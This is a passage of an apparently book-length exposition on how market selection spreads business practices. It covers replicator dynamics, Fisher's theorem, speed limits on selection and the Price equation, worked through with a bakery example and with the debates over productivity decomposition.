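In these figures, s is the difference between continuous growth rates. If the rates are ordinary yearly percentages, s is exactly ln[(1 + g₁)/(1 + g₀)]. If users grow by 15% a year and others by 5%, s is 0.091, and the time from 1% to 50% is 51 years instead of 46. The correction is larger when the growth rates differ more. With growth of 50% against none, the time rises from nine years to eleven.

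### The slow start

A practice that grows from a 1% share to a 50% share takes more than half of that time to reach 10%. Growth is slow at first because the users' advantage applies to few sales, not because the practice is less useful when it is rare. With s at 0.10, the users outgrow their rivals by 10 percentage points a year at either share, but the practice gains about a tenth of a point a year when its share is 1% and 2.5 points a year when its share is 50%.

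After five years at this speed, the share has risen from 1% to 1.6%, which an observer could easily mistake for failure. A better test is whether the odds rise by the same proportion each year, since under the formula they do so from the start.

The end is slow too, for another reason. When users have 90% of the market, the average growth rate is close to theirs, so they grow only 1 point faster than the average. Non-users still shrink relative to users at the same rate as before, but so little of the market is left to take that the users' share rises slowly. Over time, that share follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic.

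An S-shaped curve is weak evidence that selection produced it. Silverberg and colleagues repeatedly found nearly logistic curves in simulations where firms also learned by using the new technology, even though the gains and losses of individual firms followed a complicated pattern. Copying alone can also produce an S-shaped curve.

A forecast is more sensitive to s than to the starting share. Suppose order baking has either 0.5% or 2% of the market. With s at 0.10, it reaches half the market in 53 years from 0.5% and in 39 years from 2%, so a fourfold uncertainty in the starting share changes the forecast by 14 years. If the starting share is known to be 1% but s could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.10, the forecast ranges from 46 to 92 years.

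### What the formula assumes

The time formula is exact if:

- s stays the same throughout;
- no firm adopts the practice or drops it;
- no firms enter, or the entrants use the practice in the same proportion as the firms already there;
- all the firms compete in one market;
- there are enough users for good and bad luck to average out.

It doesn't assume that nobody closes, as long as s comes from the total sales of each group, closures included.

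The first condition is easy to relax if s depends only on the date. The logarithm of the odds rises each year by that year's s, so the yearly values must add up to 4.6 for the practice to go from 1% to 50%. Ten years at 0.20 contribute 2.0, and if the advantage then falls to 0.05, the remaining 2.6 takes another 52 years. Karev and colleagues solve a harder case, in which the advantage of one type over another grows with the population's average. The odds between any two types still rise exponentially in a rescaled time that runs faster as the average improves, so a single equation for that time replaces one equation for each type. An advantage that depends on how common the practice is needs a separate solution.

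The value of s can also change because the users of a practice grow at different rates. Suppose B and C in the three-firm example use some practice and A does not. The users' combined sales grow by 14% in the first year, 9 points more than A's. Because C grows faster than B, it makes up a rising share of the users' sales, and after ten years the difference is 11 points. The formula with the first year's s gives the users 84% of the market after 20 years, while the true figure is 88%. The error is modest here, but it could be much larger if a few users grow extremely fast.

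Entry matters most when the practice is rare. If users have 1% of the market, and new firms that use the practice add the same amount in a year, the odds double even if no existing user grows faster than its rivals. A forecaster who mistook that doubling for selection would estimate s at about 0.7.

Luck also matters most when x is small. When a practice accounts for one per cent of a town's bread, a single bakery may be the only one using it. If that bakery burns down, x falls to zero, and the replicator equation keeps it there because no bakery using the practice is left to grow.

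## Fisher's principle: reading the speed of selection from variance

The time formula needs the gap in growth between firms that use a practice and firms that don't. A forecaster may have only a list of firms with their shares and growth rates, and no record of their practices. Fisher's principle lets the forecaster estimate a speed from that list, because selection changes an industry's average faster when its firms differ more.

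### Average growth and the variance of growth

Average growth, ḡ, is the sum of m_i g_i over all firms, or Σ m_i g_i. Suppose that every firm keeps its own growth rate, so that the average moves only because shares move. The replicator equation gives the change in each share, and so

dḡ/dt = Σ m_i (g_i − ḡ) g_i.

The sum Σ m_i (g_i − ḡ) is zero, because the firms above the average and those below it cancel out once we count each by its share. We can therefore subtract ḡ times that sum from the right-hand side without changing anything, which leaves

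dḡ/dt = Σ m_i (g_i − ḡ)².

The right-hand side is the share-weighted variance of growth. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves the rule in the same few steps. The distance from the average is squared because a firm farther above the average gains share faster, and each point of share it gains also raises the average by more.

Here is the sum for the three firms of the earlier example, whose average growth is 9.5%.

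| Firm | Share | Growth | Distance from average | Share × distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5% | −4.5 points | 0.0010125 |
| B | 0.3 | 10% | +0.5 points | 0.0000075 |
| C | 0.2 | 20% | +10.5 points | 0.0022050 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.0032250 |

Average growth is therefore rising by 0.003225 a year, or 0.32 percentage points. If sales change in yearly steps, the rise is 0.29 points, from 9.50% to 9.79%. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, show that with steps the average growth factor rises by the variance divided by the average factor, here 0.003225/1.095. They conclude that Fisher's theorem holds for continuous growth rates, which Fisher had in mind, but not for fitness in the everyday sense of how many times a line multiplies in a generation. The distinction hardly matters when firms grow by a few per cent a year.

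Firm C has a fifth of the sales but accounts for two thirds of the variance. If a survey missed it, perhaps because it was small, the variance of the other two would be 0.0006 and the estimated speed would drop by more than 80%. Leaving out small, fast-growing firms can therefore make a forecaster greatly underestimate the speed of selection.

### The average of any other trait

The same argument works for any trait that firms keep, such as cost or waste. If firm i has the value z_i, the industry's average changes at the rate

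dz̄/dt = Σ m_i (g_i − ḡ) z_i,

which is the covariance of the trait with growth, again counting firms by their shares.

Suppose firm A throws away 12% of its bread, B 6% and C 8%, and the industry as a whole wastes 9.4%. The covariance between waste and growth is −0.093 points, so average waste falls by about a tenth of a point a year. Most of the fall comes from A losing share. Firm B wastes the least, but it contributes little to the fall because it grows only slightly faster than average.

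Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, write the covariance as the product of the trait's variance, which they describe as the fuel of selection, and the slope of a regression of fitness on the trait, which measures how intensively selection uses that variance. If either factor is zero, selection does not change the trait's average. This happens when all bakeries waste 9.4%, or when their waste has no bearing on their growth.

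In Metcalfe's theory, a firm grows at λ times its profit per unit, so the slope of growth on cost is −λ and average cost falls at λ times the variance of cost. In the earlier bakery example, λ was 0.25 per pound. If unit costs have a standard deviation of 5p, selection lowers the average by 0.06p a year. To lower it by 1p a year, the standard deviation would have to be 20p on a £2 loaf.

### The variance that belongs to one practice

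A practice is a trait that equals 1 for users and 0 for everyone else. Its average is the practice share x, and its covariance with growth is s x(1 − x), which is the replicator equation for two groups again. The part of the variance of growth that comes from the difference between users and others is

s² x (1 − x).

The most common error with Fisher's principle is to use the total variance, often the variance of profits, instead of the variance in growth due to the practice. Suppose that bakeries' profit margins have a standard deviation of 10 points, that each extra point of margin goes with half a point more growth, and that baking to order adds 4 points of margin and is done by bakeries with 1% of the market. Those bakeries then grow 2 points faster than others.

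| Variance used | Value | Implied rise in average growth |
|---|---|---|
| All differences in profit margin | 0.01 | 1 point a year |
| All differences in growth that come from margins | 0.0025 | 0.25 points a year |
| The difference due to baking to order | 0.000004 | 0.0004 points a year |

Only the last row describes the effect of the practice. The first row treats profit as growth, and the second attributes to order baking the effects of everything that makes bakeries differ, such as rent and the owner's talent.

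Much of the total variance may also be due to luck, and differences that don't last from year to year don't keep raising the average.

A practice can become common even if its variance is tiny at first. When order baking has half the market, its part of the variance will be about 25 times what it was at 1%, if its lead is still 2 points. Forecasting how a practice will spread therefore requires an estimate of s. The total variance is useful for limiting the possible values of s.

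### A ceiling on speed

A covariance is the correlation of two quantities multiplied by their standard deviations, and no correlation is greater than 1. The standard deviation of a trait that is either 0 or 1 is √(x(1 − x)). If σ is the standard deviation of growth across all firms, then through growth alone

dx/dt ≤ σ √(x (1 − x)).

*Universal constraint on nonlinear population dynamics* (Adachi, Iritani and Hamazaki, 2022) derives the general form of this limit for any trait. The limit holds however the members of a population affect one another, so a forecaster doesn't need a theory of how bakeries compete. A population reaches the limit when differences in growth are proportional to differences in the trait. For a practice, this means that all firms using it grow at one rate and all other firms at another.

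With a standard deviation of 10 points, the ceiling looks like this.

| Practice share | Fastest possible gain | Lead in growth this requires | Gain if users lead by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 point a year | 100 points | 0.05 points a year |
| 10% | 3.0 points a year | 33 points | 0.45 points a year |
| 50% | 5.0 points a year | 20 points | 1.25 points a year |

When a practice is rare, the ceiling is very loose, since a handful of firms could in principle account for all the variance by growing at an enormous rate. It is more useful for ruling things out. If the standard deviation never exceeds σ, solving the inequality gives a shortest possible time,

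years ≥ (2/σ) × (arcsin √x₁ − arcsin √x₀).

If the standard deviation of annual growth rates across firms (σ) stays at 0.10, a practice needs at least 13.7 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market when it spreads only through the faster growth of firms that use it. Anyone who forecasts that this will happen in five years has to explain why growth rates will become more spread out, or else rely on firms copying the practice.

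A real practice will be much slower than this, by an amount that depends on the correlation between the trait and growth. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) treats this correlation as an angle. A trait moves at full speed if it points in the same direction as growth and doesn't move at all if it is at right angles to it. In the waste example the correlation is −0.61, so average waste falls at 61% of the highest speed that the spread of waste and growth would allow. Order bakers with a 5-point lead and a 1% share reach only 5% of their maximum speed.

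Hoshino and colleagues also allow members of a population to change type, which biologists call mutation. A trait's speed can then differ from the speed due to selection by at most an amount that depends on how unevenly mutation increases some types and reduces others. Firms that adopt a practice change type in this sense, so if many do, the practice can spread faster than σ would otherwise allow.

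### The dispute over Fisher's theorem

The derivation assumed that each firm keeps its growth rate. If the rates change as well, average growth has another reason to move:

dḡ/dt = Var(g) + Σ m_i (dg_i/dt).

The added term is the average change in the firms' own growth rates, and Baez points out that it is zero only in special cases. It is usually large in a mature industry. Suppose the three firms sell to a town whose bread purchases grow by only 1% a year. With the same gaps as before, A now shrinks by 3.5% a year, B grows by 1.5% and C by 11.5%. If these rates stayed constant, the average would rise by 0.32 points in a year as C gained share. But the town won't buy the extra bread, so fiercer competition lowers every firm's growth rate by 0.32 points and the average stays at 1%. C still gains on the others because the gaps have not changed.

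Fisher thought about species in much the same way. According to Price, Fisher saw little of interest in the total change in average fitness, because a species whose average stayed above zero would overrun the earth and one whose average stayed below zero would die out. He therefore confined his theorem to the part of the change that selection causes in a fixed environment. Selection at every moment improves a species' fitness "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier", but the conditions then change, and the standard of fitness changes with them. Price wrote that average fitness, by any fixed standard, is about as likely to fall as to rise.

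Biologists still disagree about whether a theorem with such a restricted meaning is worth much. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, thinks it is. The geneticist Sewall Wright had pictured evolution as a population climbing hills of average fitness, and he used Fisher's theorem for the speed of the climb, over Fisher's objections. In Frank's view, Fisher wanted a law for selection as a single force, not a description of a real population's path, much as a law of physics describes one force without predicting how a complicated system will move. Selection acts on the conditions of the moment, so Frank thinks the only way to isolate it is to hold those conditions fixed. He also finds a second, rougher law in Fisher's book, which the bread town obeys along with the first. Under this law, a worse environment usually cancels the gains from selection,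 mainly because competitors improve too.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2015) accepts the mathematics but denies that the variance measures what selection causes. Selection changes how common each type is, which can change how well every type does, so selection can itself cause part of the "environmental" change.

Suppose, for example, that bakeries handing out discount vouchers grow 5 percentage points a year faster than those that don't. The vouchers also push down the price of all bread, so every bakery's growth falls by 1 point for each 10 points of share that voucher bakeries gain. When voucher bakeries have half the market, their share rises by 1.25 points a year.

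| Part of the yearly change in average growth | Points |
|---|---|
| Variance of growth (Fisher's part) | +0.0625 |
| Fall in every bakery's growth | −0.1250 |
| Total | −0.0625 |

Selection is the only process at work in this industry, yet average growth is falling. We could follow Fisher and attribute the fall to a worse environment, but the environment got worse only because selection favoured vouchers. Some philosophers defend the theorem as a description of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that "constant environment" has no meaning in such cases, since selection can't act without changing the environment.

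He seems right about this, so a high variance does not guarantee that an industry's firms will do better on average. Even as average growth declines, though, bakeries that use vouchers grow 5 points faster than the others at every stage, so the time formula still correctly predicts when they will take half the market.

Baez offers an exact replacement for the theorem, which needs no fixed environment. He measures how fast the whole mix of types is changing, by a formula that divides the square of each type's change in share by the share itself:

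speed = √( Σ (dm_i/dt)² / m_i ).

By the replicator equation, dm_i/dt is m_i (g_i − ḡ), so the sum under the root is the variance of growth and the speed is its standard deviation. This holds even if growth rates depend on the shares in a complicated way. The corresponding measure of distance comes from information theory, where it relates to how much an observer learns when one set of probabilities replaces another. An industry with two kinds of firm covers a distance of 1.37 when one kind's share rises from 1% to 50%. Dividing this by a speed of 0.10 gives the 13.7 years found above.

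So variance in fitness guarantees that a population changes, but not that its average fitness rises. Baez, in slides of the same title, illustrates this with side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three colours. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange. A replicator model of the contest can cycle, with plenty of variance in fitness and no lasting rise in the average. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) gives a condition that such models must meet for average fitness never to fall, and finds that even then, the average fitness a population finally reaches can depend on where it started.

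### How selection uses up variety

Fisher's principle gives the speed at one moment. To see what happens next, we need to know how the variance itself changes. A firm's squared distance from the average, (g_i − ḡ)², is a trait like any other, so its average changes at its covariance with growth. That comes to

dVar(g)/dt = Σ m_i (g_i − ḡ)³,

which statisticians call the third central moment. (The average ḡ moves too, but this adds nothing, since the distances from it sum to zero.) Metcalfe found the same pattern for competing firms, with the change in each moment of the distribution depending on higher ones.

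The third moment is positive when a few firms are far above the average and most are slightly below it. In the three-firm example it is 0.000186, so the variance rises at first. Firm C starts out small and far above the average, and the variance increases as C gains market share. Later, when C makes up nearly all of the industry, the variance falls as A and B shrink.

| Year | Average growth | Variance of growth | Rise in the average over the next year |
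|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0.0032 | 0.29 points |
| 10 | 12.9% | 0.0042 | 0.37 points |
| 20 | 16.4% | 0.0032 | 0.28 points |
| 30 | 18.5% | 0.0016 | 0.14 points |
| 40 | 19.4% | 0.0007 | 0.05 points |
| 50 | 19.8% | 0.0003 | 0.02 points |

Average growth can never pass 20%, because selection can make C more common but can't make any firm better than C. The variance is nearly the same at year 0 and year 20, but selection is speeding up at year 0 and slowing down at year 20. A forecaster can't tell from the variance alone whether selection is speeding up or slowing down.

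Ahmed and colleagues show how to calculate the whole average-growth column from the first year's data. The average growth factor in year 10 equals the average of the 11th powers of the firms' growth factors divided by the average of their 10th powers, with both averages weighted by today's shares. For the three firms this is 3.197/2.831, or 1.129. The method assumes that no firm changes and none enters.

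The same happens with a single practice. Its part of the variance, s² x(1 − x), rises until the practice has half the market, then falls to zero as the difference that drove the change disappears.

How long the variety lasts depends on the best firms. Smerlak and Youssef (2015), in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics*, analyse very large populations with a continuous range of fitness. If there is a best possible type, the variance eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of time, so when the time doubles, only a quarter of the variance remains. If the initial distribution is a bell curve with no upper end, the variance never falls and the average keeps climbing at a steady rate. This happens because such a curve already contains a few members at every level of fitness, however high, unlike an industry of forty bakeries.

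Selection can also reduce variety without moving the average. Andersen and Holm call this stabilizing selection. It happens when firms near some middle value grow fastest, for example when very small and very large bakeries lose market share. Their test regresses relative fitness on a trait and on the trait's squared distance from its average. The extremes are losing share if the coefficient on the squared term is negative and gaining share if it is positive.

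### What renews variety

Andersen and Holm conclude that selection comes to a halt unless innovation supplies new variance. New variance can come from firms that change their methods, from new firms that work differently, or from mistakes, as when a baker copies a rival's recipe slightly wrong.

For progress to stay steady, the supply of new variance has to match what selection removes. In year 30 of the example, the third moment is −0.00015, so selection is removing about 9% of the variance a year. Smerlak and Youssef's equations add a term for new variants, equal to the rate at which they appear times the average square of their effect on growth. To hold the variance at its year-30 level, firms with 1.5% of the industry's sales would have to make a change that year that raised or lowered their growth by 10 points. That is a lot of change for an industry whose average growth is rising by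 only 0.14 points a year.

New variety also takes a long time to speed up selection. Suppose that in year 30 a fourth firm enters with 1% of the market and grows by 30% a year. The variance rises only from 0.0016 to 0.0017, then keeps falling for nearly twenty years as A and B disappear. It peaks again, at about 0.0025, some 56 years after the newcomer arrives, when its share has caught up with C's. An innovation made in a quiet period can therefore seem to have no effect for decades, and the burst of change that follows may come when there is very little innovation.

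Errors maintain variety without producing progress. In Smerlak and Youssef's model, if every new variant is harmful or neutral, average fitness settles below the best type's fitness by exactly the rate at which variants appear, however harmful they are. Suppose that 2% of the sales of well-run bakeries pass each year to a worse method, through careless successors or botched expansions, and that nobody ever repairs the damage. To hold a constant share, the well-run bakeries must outgrow the average by the 2 points that they lose. Badly run bakeries are few if the errors are serious, because they shrink fast, and more numerous if the errors are slight, but the average is the same in both cases. Growth rates in such an industry differ permanently, but selection only removes new errors.

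Economists still find wide differences between competing firms, so selection has not used up their variety. Innovation and entry may supply new variety as fast as selection removes it, or markets may reward better firms so weakly that selection removes very little. Selection may also need more time, since when two groups of firms differ by 2 percentage points in annual growth, the ratio of their market shares takes 35 years to double. Andersen and Holm express the speed of selection as the product of a slope and a variance. The spread of productivity or profit gives only the variance, so evidence on the slope, which measures how strongly growth responds to productivity or profit, would help to decide between these explanations.

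## The Price equation: splitting change into selection and learning

Fisher's principle describes an industry in which firms stay the same and only their market shares change. Real firms also change while they compete. A bakery that is losing customers may cut its waste, and one that is growing fast may become careless. The Price equation adds the effect of shifting shares to the effect of changes within firms, and assumes nothing about the causes of either.

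### Deriving the equation

Take any trait z, such as a firm's profit rate. Firm i has share m_i and trait z_i at a first date, and m_i' and z_i' at a second. Its relative fitness, w_i, is m_i'/m_i, so m_i' = m_i w_i. Suppose for now that the same firms exist at both dates. The industry's average then changes by

Δz̄ = Σ m_i' z_i' − Σ m_i z_i.

Now write the later share as m_i w_i and the later trait as the earlier one plus its change, z_i + Δz_i. This gives

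Δz̄ = Σ m_i (w_i − 1) z_i + Σ m_i w_i Δz_i.

Relative fitness averages 1 if each firm counts in proportion to its share, so the first sum is the covariance of fitness with the trait. The second sum is the average of w_i Δz_i. Writing E for a share-weighted average, we get the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The first term is the selection effect, which would be the whole change if every firm kept its trait. The second is the learning effect, the average change in the firms' own traits, weighted by their new shares. Biologists call this second term transmission. *Price's equation made clear* describes it as everything that does not come from changes in how common the members of the population are, so it also includes bad luck.

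### The three firms again

Suppose that during the year firm A raises its profit rate from 5% to 7%, firm B stays at 10%, and firm C falls from 20% to 19%. Sales that year still grow at the rates the firms started with, so the shares change exactly as they did before.

| Firm | Share before | Share after | Profit rate before | Profit rate after | Selection (points) | Learning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
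| A | 0.500 | 0.479 | 5% | 7% | +0.09 | +0.96 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.301 | 10% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.219 | 20% | 19% | +0.20 | −0.22 |
| Industry | 1.000 | 1.000 | 9.50% | 10.53% | +0.29 | +0.74 |

The selection column multiplies each firm's change in share by the distance of its old profit rate from the average of 9.5%. Using the distance instead of the rate itself doesn't alter the total, because the changes in share add up to zero, but it makes a firm's entry positive when its change in share raises the average. A's entry is positive because A is below average and shrinks. The learning column multiplies each firm's new share by the change in its rate.

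The average profit rate rises by 1.03 points, of which 0.29 come from selection and 0.74 from learning. Most of the learning effect comes from A, which is the worst of the three firms but still has nearly half the sales.

The equation also applies to a practice, with the practice share x as the average. In the earlier example of a hundred equal bakeries, selection alone raised the share of order baking from 20% to 20.93%. Suppose that three of the 80 other bakeries switch to order baking just before the year ends, and one of the 20 users gives it up. The share then ends the year at 22.85%, a rise of 2.85 points, made up of a selection effect of 0.93 points and a learning effect of 1.92 points. A forecaster who attributed the whole rise to selection would estimate the selection coefficient s at 0.17, three times its true value of 0.057.

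### Doing it with two censuses

Andersen and Holm describe the data the equation needs, and Holm adds the terms for firms that open or close.

1. List all the firms in the population at two dates, with their sales and the trait at each date.
2. Match the firms. Count a spin-off as part of its parent. If two firms merged, divide the merged firm between them in proportion to their sizes at the first date.
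3. Work out each firm's share of total sales at each date, and the average of the trait at each date.
4. For the firms present at both dates, the selection effect is Σ (m_i' − m_i)(z_i − z̄), and the learning effect is Σ m_i' Δz_i.
5. For the entrants, add Σ m_i' (z_i' − z̄). Entrants raise the average if their trait is above the industry's average at the first date.
6. For the firms that closed, subtract Σ m_i (z_i − z̄). Closures raise the average if those firms were below it.
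7. Check that the four effects add up to the change in the average. If they don't, the matching or the arithmetic is wrong.

A firm that closes has a relative fitness of zero, so its term could also be included in the selection effect. Listing closures separately shows how much selection happens through failure. Entrants can't be included in the selection effect because they have no earlier share to grow from.

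A survey's inclusion rules can create false entrants and closures. Holm left out Danish firms with fewer than eight full-time employees, so a firm that grew to eight counted as an entrant and one that fell below eight counted as a closure.

The interval between the censuses also affects the answer. Suppose two firms of equal size have profit rates of 20% and 10%, and each firm's sales grow at its profit rate. After a year the firms swap rates. After two years both have grown by 32%, so their shares are equal again and a single comparison over the two years shows no selection. Two yearly comparisons show selection favoring one firm in the first year and the other in the second. The selection effect is 0.22 percentage points each year, 0.43 in all, which the learning effect cancels.

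Holm expects selection to look weaker over long intervals because the calculation assumes that a firm's trait at the first date governs its growth throughout. Entry and exit look larger over long intervals. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compare figures for US manufacturing in which plants that closed within a year had 2% of employment and those that closed within ten years had 28%. A ten-year comparison also misses entrants that fail before the second census, so it counts only the survivors. Yearly censuses are better for forecasting if the data are not too noisy.

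### A family of decompositions

Economists who study productivity developed very similar calculations, often without knowing Price's work. Andersen quotes Metcalfe's remark that evolutionary economists had been using the equation for some years before they noticed. The versions differ mainly in how they handle an awkward remainder, which is easier to see in a simpler case.

A bakery sells 100 loaves at £2 and takes £200. A year later it sells 110 loaves at £2.20 and takes £242. The ten extra loaves at the old price account for £20 of the increase, and the extra 20p on the original 100 loaves accounts for another £20. The remaining £2 arises only because both quantity and price rose, and there is no single right way to assign it. A change in an industry average can be split the same way, with market shares in place of loaves and firms' traits in place of price.

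The Price equation counts the remainder, Σ (m_i' − m_i) Δz_i, as learning. Foster and colleagues report it separately as the "cross" effect. Their "within" effect is Σ m_i Δz_i, which uses the old shares, and their "between" effect is the selection effect. Holm derives their formula from the Price equation in a few lines, and the only difference is that theirs splits the learning effect into the within and cross effects. Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev, who studied Israeli industry, divided the remainder equally between selection and learning by using averages of the two dates throughout. An older version by Baily, Hulten and Campbell in 1992 counted all of it as selection.

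| Method | Within firms | Between firms | Cross | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.74 | 0.29 | – | Separating selection from all other change |
| Foster and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.29 | −0.06 | Asking what firms' own changes were worth at their old shares |
| Griliches and Regev | 0.77 | 0.26 | – | Data with errors in firms' size or output |
| Baily, Hulten and Campbell | 0.80 | 0.23 | – | Comparison with older studies |
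| Olley and Pakes | 0.33 | 0.70 | – | Data that do not follow firms over time |

All five rows describe the three firms above, and each adds up to 1.03. The cross effect is negative because A improved while losing share and C got worse while gaining share.

The remainder is small here, but errors in the data can make it large. Suppose two bakeries each have ten bakers who together make 100 loaves an hour at both dates. The first census wrongly records eight bakers at one bakery, and the second wrongly records eight at the other. Recorded hourly output per baker is then 12.5 and 10 loaves at the first date, and the reverse at the second. If bakeries are weighted by their recorded staff, the method of Foster and colleagues gives a within effect of +0.28, a between effect of +0.28 and a cross effect of −0.56. The method of Griliches and Regev, which averages the two dates, correctly gives zero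 for both of its effects. Real errors seldom cancel exactly, but Foster and colleagues also conclude that averaging makes a decomposition less sensitive to them. They still prefer their own method, because averaging leaves some of the reallocation between firms in the within effect.

In their study of the telecommunications equipment industry, Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes instead split the average at a single date into the simple mean of the firms, which ignores their size, and a term that is positive when larger firms have higher values. For the three firms, the simple mean is 11.67%, and the second term is negative, at −2.17 points, because the largest firm is the least profitable. A year later, the mean has risen by 0.33 points to 12%, and the second term has risen by 0.70 points to −1.47.

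The second figure would have risen by 0.47 points even if no firm's share had changed, because the firm that improved happened to be a large one. It is therefore risky to read this figure, as economists often do, as the gain from moving sales towards better firms. A researcher can use the method on two surveys that don't identify the same firms, but a forecaster has to match firms to estimate how fast selection spreads a practice.

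### What to compare entrants with

Step 5 above compares an entrant with the industry's average at the first date, before the entrant had opened. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, object to this. Suppose every firm in an industry raises its output per worker from 100 to 110, while new firms identical to the rest replace a fifth of the industry. The replacement does not change the average. Yet the method of Foster and colleagues attributes 2 of the 10 points to entry, and Griliches and Regev's attributes 1 point to entry and 1 to exit.

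Melitz and Polanec instead compare entrants with surviving firms at the second date, and closing firms with surviving firms at the first date. The choice of comparison can change the sign of the result. Suppose A, B and C together have 90% of sales at both dates, and otherwise change as before. A firm with the other 10% of sales and a profit rate of 2% closes, and a newcomer with a profit rate of 10% takes its place.

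| Source of change (points) | Foster and colleagues | Griliches and Regev | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving firms | 0.931 | 0.931 | 1.034 |
| Entry | +0.125 | +0.038 | −0.053 |
| Exit | +0.675 | +0.762 | +0.750 |
| Total | 1.731 | 1.731 | 1.731 |

The newcomer is better than the old average of 8.75% but worse than the survivors' average of 10.53%. The industry's average would be higher without it, so the negative figure seems right.

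In Slovenian manufacturing, output per worker rose by about 50 points on a logarithmic scale from 1995 to 2000. Entry contributed 9.9 of those points under the method of Foster and colleagues, 4.1 under Griliches and Regev's, and −2.3 under Melitz and Polanec's. The last figure is negative because entrants were less productive than survivors in every year.

For the surviving firms, Melitz and Polanec use Olley and Pakes's split, which has the drawback described above. A forecaster can instead use the Price equation, which divides the survivors' 1.034 points into 0.29 and 0.74. For a practice, the contribution of entry is then the entrants' share of sales multiplied by the difference between the practice's share among entrants and its share among survivors.

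### Is an identity worth anything?

The Price equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any two lists of matched firms. Some critics think this makes it empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues gathered the objections in 2012. The central one is that an identity can't predict the next change and can't explain a past one, since its two sides contain the same information.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the Price equation to a property of songs as it passes from one set of people to those they influenced. The calculation uses only figures the researcher already has, and it doesn't predict change in the next generation, for whom the covariance may be different. Biologists call this problem dynamical insufficiency. The article concedes most of this, but argues that critics who dismiss the equation because of it have missed the point.

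In the three-firm example, the selection effect falls from 0.29 points in the first year to 0.20 in the second, because A has improved and C has slipped, making the firms more alike. A forecaster could not have predicted A's improvement from the first year's equation. Even calculating the 0.20 requires a rule from outside the equation, that sales grow at a rate equal to the profit on capital.

Frank answered the critics in the same year. He argued that the equation organises whatever causes a user puts into it, and that forecasting requires added assumptions about those causes. Price had claimed no more than this in 1972, when he wrote that he meant the equation mainly for deriving general relations and clarifying ideas, "rather than for numerical calculation" (quoted in Andersen and Holm).

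How much a forecaster must add to the Price equation depends on the trait. According to *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, a population with only two types needs the least, because its average fixes the whole distribution. A practice that firms either use or don't fits this case. If 20% of sales come from users, 80% come from non-users, and a forecaster who supplies s and the rate of adoption can repeat the calculation year after year. With more types, or a trait that varies by degrees, the average no longer determines the distribution. A common solution is to assume that the trait follows a bell curve, though that assumption is doubtful for a dozen firms.

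Van Veelen and colleagues also object that Cov(w, z) isn't a real covariance because it doesn't come from a probability model. Andersen and Holm reply that it is the covariance of a complete population, not an estimate from a sample. This is a fair answer if the researcher has data on every firm, but a survey of only some firms needs separate treatment of sampling error. Even with data on every firm, chance alone can inflate the covariance, as the workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* warns.

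The hardest question is whether the two terms measure causes. *Price's equation made clear* holds that every kind of selection can be written as a covariance, but that a covariance can also arise without selection. In the earlier reindeer example, the avalanche and the wolverine can produce the same covariance. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) treats the terms as answers to "what if" questions. If no firm had changed its profit rate, the average would have risen by 0.29 points. If no share had changed, it would have risen by 0.80. These add up to 1.09, more than the actual 1.03, and the difference is the cross effect.

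Both answers assume that shares and profit rates move independently of each other. Suppose A improved because it was losing customers. Then part of the 0.74 points of learning is an indirect result of selection. Andersen and Holm expect this to be common, because managers respond to competitive pressure, whereas genes don't mutate in helpful directions when an animal is in trouble. They add that the learning term is far smaller than the selection term in biology but often larger in studies of firms. The equation can't be used to measure how much of the learning was a response to selection, so a researcher would have to test that separately, for instance by checking whether firms that had recently lost share improved more than similar firms that hadn't.

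Van Veelen seems right that the Price equation predicts nothing, and Frank seems right that it was never meant to do so alone. In a forecast, it mainly helps keep the forecaster from counting adoption as selection, a mistake that tripled the estimate of s in the bakery example.

### Selection that leaves the average alone

Stabilizing selection can reduce an industry's variety without changing its average. Andersen and Holm distinguish it from directional selection, which changes the average, and diversifying selection, which increases the variance.

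Suppose three groups of bakeries have equal sales. One bakes none of its bread to order, one bakes half, and one bakes all of it. The table shows each group's share of sales after ten years under three patterns of yearly growth.

| Type of selection | Growth (none, half, all) | Shares after ten years | Average baked to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | 0%, 3%, 6% | 24%, 33%, 43% | 60% |
| Stabilizing | 0%, 6%, 0% | 26%, 47%, 26% | 50% |
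| Diversifying | 6%, 0%, 6% | 39%, 22%, 39% | 50% |

In the second and third rows, the selection effect on the average is zero every year, although the gaps in growth are as large as in the first row. A researcher can detect this kind of selection by applying the Price equation to the variance, which is the average of the firms' squared distances from the mean.

The split needs careful interpretation because the "learning" effect on variance can be nonzero even when no member of the population changes. Andersen and Holm found this when they simulated 1,000 members whose values were spread evenly over a range and stayed fixed. After four rounds of directional selection, the average had risen by 0.69 standard deviations and the variance had fallen from 1 to 0.68. The equation split this fall of 0.32 into a selection effect of +0.16 and a learning effect of −0.48. The −0.48 arose because the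 average moved, which changed every member's distance from it. It equals minus the square of the average's movement, so this effect is negligible for yearly changes but not for long intervals.

In another of their simulations, the fittest value lay 0.7 standard deviations above the starting average. The average rose by 0.59 and the variance fell to 0.39, much as under directional selection. A researcher who looked only at these totals could expect the average to keep rising, but it was about to stop near 0.7. Splitting the change in variance distinguishes the two cases, because the selection effect was −0.26 here and +0.16 under directional selection.

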